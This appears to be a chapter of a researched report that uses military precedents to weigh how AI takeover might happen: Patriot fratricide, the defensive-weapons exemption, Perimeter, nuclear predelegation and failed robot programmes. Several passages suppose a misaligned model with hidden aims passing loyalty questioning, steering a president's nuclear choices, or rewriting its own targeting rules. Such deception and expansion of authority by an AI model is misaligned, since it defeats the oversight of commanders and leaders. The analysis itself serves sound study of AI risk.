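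The general who asked for Hawley's study of the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at this kind of work because their attention drifts while nothing happens and they lose track of which aircraft are where. When the software proposes a shot, they have seconds to work that out again, using skills they rarely practise. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that said operators had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

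Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crews in Iraq had the formal authority to stop a shot, but most of the actual authority lay with the software. Experiments on automation bias, covered later, test how common this is. Hawley had warned the Army about the problem in an unpublished 1992 paper and so had some stake in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board separately reached much the same view of the training and procedures.

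Better training might help, though Hawley doubts that any amount would make people reliable monitors. After the 1991 war, however, the Army cut crews' training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. Automation had made the job look easier, so it was tempting to spend less on the people meant to check the machine.

### Whether the authority came back

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

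A sceptic can fairly cite this as proof that armed forces do take authority away from machines, and withhold it for years. But withdrawing it carried very little risk in 2003, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping. The decision would have been much harder if missiles had been landing on coalition bases every night.

The Army also tried to make crews better at supervising the software. It taught trainees to question its classifications and tested a larger command post, modelled on the one in Aegis cruisers, to replace the two people in a van. Hawley reports that during a 2006 trial of the new command post and new software, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

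### The defensive exemption

US policy treats defensive weapons of this kind more leniently than other autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Directive 3000.09 waives this review for a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises it and can stop an engagement;
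- it attacks materiel, which means equipment, and does not select people as targets;
- it provides local defence for a base with people on it, or for a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle;
- it is there to stop a "time-critical or saturation" attack, meaning one that comes too fast or with too many weapons at once for people to handle.

The weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and commanders may not use it for other purposes without specific approval. The limit to materiel protects people less than it may seem to, because the directive doesn't exclude occupied equipment, such as a Tornado jet with two men inside.

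The exemption has already grown. In 2012 it covered crewed bases and weapons carried on board the crewed platforms they defended. The 2023 revision added "networked" defence, in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects. It also added a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vessels, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. These additions widened the exemption, although Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, described it as "clarifications and refinements", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. The US Navy could now give a fleet of armed drones autonomous weapons to protect itself without a senior review, so long as an operator could intervene, but it would still need a review if the fleet used autonomous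 weapons to attack shipping.

### Drone swarms and the orders of autumn 2026

Small drones strain air defences mainly by arriving in large numbers. A drone flying at 50 m/s that a base's radar picks up 5 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, which is longer than a ship gets against a subsonic missile. One operator can deal with a single drone in that time, but if forty come at once, the operator has two and a half seconds for each. A swarm is a saturation attack in the directive's sense, and since drones are cheap, many more places may face one. That could be a reason to give almost any base or power station the sort of automatic defence that once mainly protected warships.

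In a memo dated September 28, 2026, and released on October 2, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to speed up its defences against drones. The memo covers radio frequencies and safety reviews, and aims to cut software approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed testing (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version issued on November 5 tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

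The orders will probably put more counter-drone weapons in more places, but none of the reported provisions widens the defensive exemption or changes who, or what, may decide to fire. The orders may still affect how carefully officials use the exemption, because officials now have to report a risk when they turn down a system but apparently not when they approve one. Many of these defences will also protect bases inside the United States, where nearly every aircraft overhead is harmless and friendly aircraft outnumber enemy ones by even more than they did over Iraq.

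Proposals for future defences go further. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) imagines a "drone bubble", a flock of small armed drones that hovers over a base or moves ahead of advancing troops and flies into enemy aircraft. A soldier with a tablet would supervise it, but if the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun, its commander could release that soldier to fight and leave the drones to carry on alone. Supervision would then end just when the drones were doing the most fighting. This arrangement would fit badly with the exemption, which depends on an operator who can intervene. The bubble would also resemble the orchestration software in the strait much more than Phalanx does, because it moves, covers a wide area and coordinates many weapons.

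### How far the precedent reaches

Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems, argue that decades of use have quietly lowered the standard for human control. As machines did more, operators moved from controlling the weapon to watching it, and governments came to treat this as normal. Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in all their detailed cases an air defence system shot down the wrong aircraft, so the cases can't show how often such failures happen. The general trend is hard to dispute, though. Deveraux, who wants the US military to be able to use autonomous weapons, also describes autonomy in missile defence as accepted despite several deadly incidents, and expects analysts to argue that offensive weapons need autonomy for the same reason, speed.

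This record counts against any claim that officers will never give a machine standing permission to kill. They have done so for decades, and they kept the technology after fatal mistakes. But they gave that permission for a narrow job. A doctrine statement can describe an incoming missile well enough because speed, height and direction separate it from most other things. Nobody can write a comparable rule for "ships that are helping the enemy". A Phalanx gun's record is also almost no evidence about whether a capable model would be safe in the same role, because the gun has no aims to hide and can't extend its own authority.

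The acceptance of defensive weapons didn't lead quickly to offensive ones either. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew toward an area and searched for a ship to attack, but the Navy never fired one at an enemy. The later Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, meant to find and attack vehicles on land, passed its tests, but the Pentagon didn't field it. A former official quoted by Deveraux says that leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area grew or the mission got longer. Large search areas and long missions are two of the features that would make delegated authority useful in a takeover. But Deveraux also blames high costs and crude target recognition, and cheap drones and better AI are reducing both problems.

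Air defence could also move closer to giving AI the kind of authority that would make a takeover possible, even if the weapons stayed the same. At present, people write the rules, called doctrine statements, that tell an automatic system what to shoot. If attackers changed their tactics every few hours, a navy might let a model rewrite these rules to keep up. The model would then be choosing the targets, even though the weapons would still follow fixed rules.

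## Automated nuclear retaliation

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system that could help launch thousands of nuclear warheads. Its reason was a shortage of time, which is also why a ship's crew lets an automatic gun decide when to shoot at a few incoming missiles. An enemy that killed the Soviet leaders in the first minutes of a war, in what strategists call a decapitating strike, might leave most Soviet missiles intact but nobody alive with the authority to fire them.

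The system matters to the question of AI takeover mainly as a precedent. Governments have rarely felt stronger pressure to hand a decision to a machine, so how they responded is some guide to what they might do with AI.

### How Perimeter worked

In the early years of the Soviet missile force, the General Staff, the top military body, sent launch orders over the general-purpose military communication system, according to Podvig (2025). In the 1970s Soviet engineers devised a backup named Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with making the troubled project work and says Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

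Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials confirmed key details. As Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, describes it, a launch would go like this:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker outside Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it lets the station operate without further orders.
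2. Instruments watch for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If both occur, the station puts together a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. For about 30 minutes they fly over the missile fields, broadcasting it.
5. The missiles below fire without any action by their own crews.

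On November 13, 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The first was a command rocket, and its signal launched the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

Soviet leaders did not leave Perimeter fully active, and its authority was meant to last for only one crisis. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a *Wired* article based partly on interviews with Yarynich, reports that the system lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and tested its links to the General Staff. If a weapon had hit and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

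### How automatic it was

Accounts differ on the role of the people in the bunker. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. In Thompson's version, the duty officer decides whether to launch. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners also considered, but rejected, a version in which computers alone would give the order. Yarynich was a source for both Hoffman and Thompson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had relied on separate witnesses.

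The two versions may differ less than they seem to, because an officer could disobey an order to turn the key, or might turn it despite being free to refuse. An officer with that freedom would be alone underground with a checklist and evidence that the enemy had just destroyed the country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Russia has kept the system, but its current design is largely secret. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces saying in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander saying in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither statement shows whether a person still makes the final decision.

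Perimeter may have made hasty human decisions less likely. Thompson argues that the Soviets built it partly to deter themselves. Without it, a leader who received an unclear warning had to either launch on what might be a false alarm or risk losing the chance to retaliate. With it switched on, the leader could wait, because retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument for automation, but it works only if the machine is very unlikely to fire by mistake. A RAND report lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three paths to an accidental nuclear war.

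### Advance permission for American commanders

American officials feared decapitation too. Secret US studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill US leaders and destroy their means of sending orders, according to Blair (2014). Presidents responded by giving senior officers conditional permission to launch, known as predelegation. Soviet leaders turned to automation instead, because predelegation clashed with a political culture of control from the top.

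In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons for air defence, and he later extended it to other kinds of attack. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes rules that let the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they had no time or no means to reach the president. The rules also covered non-nuclear attacks, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun US forces in West Germany with conventional ones.

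The version for Strategic Air Command set conditions very similar to Perimeter's. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers to a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States and a loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top officers. What the commander could do next is still redacted in the published text. Blair noticed the same resemblance in 1993 and wrote that such arrangements had lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

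Eisenhower therefore gave people a form of standing authority for much the same reason that the Soviets built a machine. The permission stayed in force for years, but officers could use it only until they could reach the president or a successor. He repeatedly tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority through "accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he said that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.

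Eisenhower's main safeguard was that he knew whom he was trusting. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and he wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet them and make sure that they agreed on the "letter and spirit". Officials could question an AI model in the same way, but a model with aims of its own might give all the right answers. Generals can also lie, but others have watched their careers for decades, and one general's disloyalty doesn't imply that the rest are disloyal. If several AI systems ran on the same model, a fault in it might make all of them disloyal.

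### What Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, which the system misclassified as rocket flames.

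Unlike the warning software, Petrov had an idea of what an American attack would look like and reasons to doubt his equipment. But he had no power to launch anything, and if he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might still have waited for the radars, so people overstate his role when they say he prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. His one good judgement also doesn't show that people are reliable in this role. Five years later, the crew of the Vincennes had accurate data and still shot down an airliner.

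The false alarm would not have set off Perimeter, which monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil rather than incoming missiles. A system triggered by explosions is much harder to set off falsely, but it can act only after the country has been hit.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (August 2019), US deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need a more ambitious system. They argue that new weapons are shrinking the time a president has to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles may go unnoticed until very late.

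They propose that the president choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fits, and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. It would therefore be exposed to the kind of error Petrov caught.

Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives:

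- build forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains;
- strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming;
- put missiles close to rivals so that they face the same shortage of time and agree to negotiate.

They do not insist on the AI option, and they concede a basic problem with it, which is that nobody can learn nuclear war by repetition, the way software learned Go by playing huge numbers of games.

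Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sums up the idea as giving AI "control over the launch button". In the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) disputes the premise. He points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, which gives a president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't get near the military headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do threaten Washington, but they also did during the Cold War.

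O'Brien also doubts that the system would have trustworthy data. Go players can always see the whole board, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy has strong reasons to feed false information to US sensors and may destroy many of them. In 2019, O'Brien thought that software would handle this ambiguity worse than people. Today's models are far more capable, which weakens that judgement. But no model can recover data from a destroyed satellite, and an enemy that knew AI was in charge would study how to deceive it.

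His alternatives are mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and submarines carrying a "letter of last resort". In Britain, the prime minister writes these letters to tell submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Submarines at sea are the best answer to Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because they can survive an attack and retaliate days later. A president who knows this has much less reason to decide within six minutes, or to let a machine decide.

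Supporters of the "dead hand" proposal replied in War on the Rocks that AI was only one of four options, and predicted that competition with Russia and China could override today's objections. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their call in March 2024, but official US policy went against their proposal.

### Official promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this a nonbinding consensus. The agreement was still notable because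 China had not joined the 2022 pledge. Russia, the only country known to have built an automated retaliation system, joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the Lima agreement.

Congress put a similar principle into the US defence act for 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section is also favourable to AI in early warning, communications and planning, provided that officials take care. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from an advocacy group that helped to draft the section, says that the section keeps final authorization with humans. The section's wording is looser than that, because it says what AI "should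 not" do and sets no penalty.

US policy became less explicit in June 2026, when the White House memorandum NSPM-11 cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order on AI, and its "associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes a framework issued with the older order that banned certain uses of AI. One ban was on removing a human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions.

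NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it describes the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". The Washington Examiner headline *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) presents this as a promise about nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable inference, but the cancelled framework had made the promise explicitly. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which might contain a nuclear rule. A presidential memorandum can't repeal a law, so section 1638 still applies.

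Congress may replace the lost ban with a stronger one. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include limits on military AI in the act. In November Donald Trump and Xi discussed human involvement in military AI decisions more broadly, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

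### Warning and planning without launch authority

Most of these texts focus on the launch decision, but AI is more likely to enter nuclear command through other tasks. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) expects the United States to use AI to track enemy missiles, guide interceptors and draw up possible responses, from limited strikes to full retaliation. The wider modernization of US nuclear command will cost an estimated $154 billion over ten years. During a contract dispute, a Pentagon official asked the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic whether the company would object to its model helping to shoot down missiles in a nuclear war, and he reportedly said it would not.

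Some military uses of AI could make war less likely. In 1962 US intelligence photographed a Soviet ship loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. O'Brien, who opposes AI control of launches, uses this case to argue for AI that finds such connections quickly.

Leaders may trust the results too much. Suppose a model reports a 95% chance that an attack is under way and gives a president three possible responses, with eight minutes to choose. If the president orders one of them, the country has kept its promise of human control, but the model has supplied both the reason for the order and the list of choices. A misaligned model in that position could help start a war even if it had no authority to launch weapons. Later experiments have tested what models recommend in simulated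 nuclear crises.

Perimeter is better evidence about the launch itself. Soviet leaders feared destruction within minutes and already had machines that could relay an order from a bunker to missiles across the country. They automated most of the launch chain, but kept the system inactive until a crisis and kept a crew in the bunker for the last step. This favours the sceptics, though how far it applies to future AI depends on why the designers kept the crew. Better models could remove the reason if the designers distrusted the computers of the 1980s, but would change much less if they wanted a human to make the final choice however good the machine was.

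## Past predictions of robotic armies and how they turned out

Soviet leaders chose not to let computers give the final order to launch, though they could have. From 2000 onward, by contrast, the US Congress and Army wanted large numbers of combat robots and spent billions of dollars on programmes that included them, but got very few. This failure is the sceptics' best historical evidence against predictions that armed forces will soon put machines in charge of their weapons. How far that evidence applies today depends on why the American plans failed.

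### The goals for 2010 and 2015

The US defence act for 2001 set a goal for a third of the country's deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress went further in the defence act for 2007, according to Laird's *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition*. It told the Pentagon to prefer uncrewed systems, and to develop a new crewed one only after certifying that an uncrewed one could not do the job.

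In 2010 the deep-strike fleet still consisted of crewed aircraft. The Air Force had armed drones such as the Reaper over Afghanistan, but pilots on the ground flew them, and they could not have survived against strong air defences. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, conceded that the Army would also fall well short of the 2015 goal. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that she called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The Army did have bomb-disposal robots, and by 2009 there were thousands in Iraq, but they were not combat vehicles.

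Both goals concerned crews, not authority. The Air Force could have met the first with remotely piloted bombers that decided nothing for themselves.

### Future Combat Systems

The Army's best chance of meeting the ground goal was Future Combat Systems (FCS), the largest acquisition programme it had ever planned. Development began in May 2003 under Boeing. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new vehicles, drones and sensors that shared a single wireless network. The crewed vehicles would be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane, so their armour would be thin and their crews would rely on finding the enemy first.

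At its largest, the plan covered 18 systems. Eight were crewed vehicles, and the other ten were:

- four sizes of drone, the smallest of which fitted in a backpack;
- a 29-pound robot for searching buildings and tunnels;
- a 2.5-ton robotic vehicle that could carry supplies, clear mines or, in one version, carry weapons;
- a larger Armed Robotic Vehicle, with assault and scouting versions;
- a box of 15 missiles that soldiers could fire from a distance;
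- unattended ground sensors;
- unattended munitions.

In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the Army expected the programme to cost $159 billion and that important technologies were still immature (*Decisions Needed to Shape Army's Combat Systems for the Future*, 2009). Army generals disputed GAO's findings (DefenceTalk, *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS*, 2009). Less than three weeks later, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the crewed vehicles and restructure the rest, which in effect ended FCS. The Army had spent about $14 billion on it.

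GAO's Paul Francis explained what had gone wrong to a Senate subcommittee that June. Pentagon policy called for every critical technology to be mature before development began, but in 2003 only 40% were close, according to Francis (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*. The Army still planned to finish development in about five and a half years. The software estimate grew from 33 million lines of code to 114 million, and the vehicles' weight grew from 19 tons to 29, which ruled out the C-130 as their main transport. By 2009 the Army had spent about 60% of its development money and reached only the preliminary design stage.

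The Army commissioned its own study from RAND in 2010. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) also blames immature technology, but says more about how the Army made decisions. Planners had treated wargames as proof that the concept would work. Leaders had publicly promised to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, which made it hard to relax the weight limit later. Branches of the Army wrote detailed requirements for their own equipment, at the expense of the brigade as a whole. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed that good information could not replace armour, and Gates gave this as one of his reasons for cancelling the vehicles.

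The robots had mixed results. The Army postponed the Armed Robotic Vehicle in 2003 to save money, restored it in 2004 and returned it to the research laboratories in a 2006 restructuring. The missile box failed a test in February 2010, when two missiles hit and four missed. Soldiers found the smallest drone too loud and too heavy. The small ground robot, which an operator steered with a video game controller, did better. Soldiers said they would take it to war as it was, and the Army approved 48 for a brigade in Afghanistan.

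Neither Gates's reasons nor the main lessons in RAND's study include a refusal to trust robots with weapons. RAND does report that some people writing the requirements doubted that information from the network could keep soldiers alive with less armour, and that doubt turned out to be justified.

### The strike drone that became a tanker

The Navy came closer to a working combat drone. In 1999 it began research with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on an uncrewed aircraft for carriers, at first mainly for reconnaissance. In 2003 the Pentagon merged this project with an Air Force one and planned a drone that could attack targets deep inside defended territory, but it ended the joint programme in 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015), the Air Force was to develop a new bomber instead, while the Navy continued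 with a carrier drone. The watchdog group POGO (2018) describes the Air Force as "happy" to get a crewed bomber.

In 2013 the Navy's X-47B demonstrator took off from a carrier and landed on one. The programme cost more than $1.4 billion. But senior officers had already scaled back plans for its successor. In December 2012 they changed the requirements to favour surveillance in airspace without serious defences, and made affordability the top priority. The Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare attributed the cut in strike capability to "fiscal realities".

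In 2016 the Navy gave up on a combat drone and asked for a tanker drone instead, now called the MQ-25 Stingray. Its F/A-18 fighters had been refuelling one another, and the tanker would free them to fight. Two former Pentagon officials called the decision to end the strike effort "strategic malpractice of the highest order", according to POGO. The first developmental aircraft flew in April 2026, and the Pentagon expects the MQ-25 to enter service in 2029, four years later than first planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026).

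According to Janes, Representative Rob Wittman complained in Congress that a far less capable tanker had displaced the strike drone. Vice Admiral Kilby replied that the Navy first wanted to learn to launch, land and move a drone around a crowded ship. That is a sensible reason to start with a tanker, but it doesn't explain why the Navy had already dropped the strike mission in favour of surveillance.

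A shortage of money is also hard to separate from a service's priorities. The Navy found money for a carrier drone, the MQ-25, whose programme will cost an estimated $19.4 billion. It chose a drone that helps fighter pilots over one that might eventually have replaced them. No official said the Navy made this choice to avoid replacing pilots, but that explanation fits what it bought.

### Which causes still apply

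If a plan failed because the technology didn't work, its failure is weak evidence of what will happen once the technology works. Resistance from the military services or distrust of machines could continue even then. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause contributed.

| Plan | Technology | Money | Service interests | Distrust of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 | Large: still unproven on carriers | Unclear | Probably some: the Air Force got a bomber instead | No direct evidence |
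| A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015 | Large | Large | Unclear | No direct evidence |
| Future Combat Systems | Large | Large | Some: branches put their own equipment first | Doubts about the network |
| Carrier strike drone | Smaller: the demonstrator worked | Large, according to officials | Probably large | No direct evidence |

The carrier drone best supports the sceptics, because the Navy decided against a combat role even after its demonstrator had passed the hardest test. Future Combat Systems (FCS) is the most famous case but supports them less, because its vehicles were too heavy and its network was unproven, so the Army never had to decide whether to trust a working robotic brigade.

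Official documents may understate distrust, because an official can blame the budget more easily than admit to fearing a weapon. The Pentagon shelved the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition partly for fear that it would hit the wrong targets, which makes that program better evidence of distrust than any plan in the table.

The interests of the military services can also change. In 2006, pilots had strong reasons to protect crewed aircraft, but few officers had careers that depended on drones. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put a four-star officer in charge of drones and create careers that depend on them.

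### When forecasts were too low

Armed forces have adopted uncrewed systems much faster when a war created an urgent need for them. The US Army got its first small robots to Afghanistan through a rapid-purchasing office, and thousands more followed in Iraq. Russia and Ukraine have since bought cheap drones by the million. The United States was not fighting a war of that size, and the Pentagon's Replicator programme missed its target of fielding thousands of drones by August 2025.

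Forecasts of AI capability have also tended to be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with events. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

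Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Forecasters missed by the most on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they guessed 20 percentage points too low. The boldest predictions were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario of an extremely rapid takeoff published in 2025. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

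### Why capability and adoption forecasts err in opposite directions

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2025 that a model will be able to command a drone fleet in 2032, and that a navy will put one in charge the same year. A model is good enough in 2027, five years earlier than predicted. But the navy needs ten years to buy drones, test them, write doctrine and train officers, so the fleet enters service in 2037, five years later than predicted.

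People tend to underestimate AI capability because it can improve by a steady multiple. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a gain of two points will expect too little next time. Forecasters who are thinking about the technology can also easily forget some of the many steps in adoption, any of which can hold up the rest. Official forecasts are often sales pitches too, because an agency that wants money for a robot has a reason to promise it early, as the Army did with FCS.

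AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of prominent predictions, fits this pattern. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, and it was about a capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts chosen because they drew attention are weak evidence, though. Todd found a similar split in the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output or employment so far.

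Adoption forecasts can also be too low. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. An office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while an army needs years to replace its tanks. Military delegation could happen at either speed. A navy without drones has to build them first, but one that already has them might give software more authority by changing a setting, as Patriot crews did in 1991.

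### What the base rate can support

The two 2001 goals, FCS, and the carrier strike drone make four robotic-force plans, and all four failed. If each had an even chance of success, four failures in a row would still happen one time in 16.

The four cases also overlap. FCS was supposed to supply robots that would have counted toward the 2015 goal, and the carrier drone grew out of work that Congress meant to support with the 2010 goal. If they really amount to two cases, an even chance of success would produce the same record one time in four. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of success next time as

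(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

The formula gives a 17% chance of success after four failures and 25% after two. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and with this little evidence that assumption strongly affects the result. These plans are also well known partly because they failed, and a fairer sample would include less famous successes such as the bomb-disposal robots.

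The record justifies doubt about peacetime goals with deadlines. Such plans tend to finish late, and the machines may end up doing safer jobs than their sponsors intended. The record is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a major war. It also measures how many vehicles lacked crews, which is a poor guide to how much authority software will hold. An air force could replace every pilot with a remote operator without giving software any authority, and an army that kept all its crews could still let a model choose their targets.

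Current forecasts have the same gap. The Navy has said that up to 40% of its future carrier air wing could be uncrewed, according to Defense Daily's *MQ-25 May Add ISR And Strike*, but that projection doesn't cover who or what would choose the targets. Bondar and Mande expect that orchestration software will soon select targets and order strikes without a human operator. This is closer to a forecast of delegation, but they gave no date or probability. A forecast that people could score would have to be more specific, such as the probability that before 2030 any navy will let software choose targets for a hundred drones for a week without a new human order.

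## Jamming and drone autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

American planners promised robots on a peacetime schedule, but Russia and Ukraine have needed them to keep fighting. By July 2026 drones carried out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%, though he was promoting an "Army of Robots" at the time.

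Most of these drones need a pilot to control them by radio, so each army tries to jam the other's links. The Associated Press article *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* describes the ability to operate under jamming as central to the competition. The two armies' responses to jamming are probably the best evidence so far of what a military lets machines decide when its orders may not reach them.

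### Why jamming works best near the target

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its camera sends video to the pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres in that time. Some larger drones also depend on satellites, using GPS to find their position and sometimes Starlink to carry video and commands.

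A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone uses. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by a factor of

(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)².

If the pilot and the jammer transmit at equal power, and the pilot is 10 km from the drone while the jammer is 250 m away, the jammer's signal at the drone is 40², or 1,600, times stronger. The two signals are equal when the drone is halfway between them. A small jammer on a tank therefore does little until the drone is close, and then it drowns out the pilot's signal almost completely.

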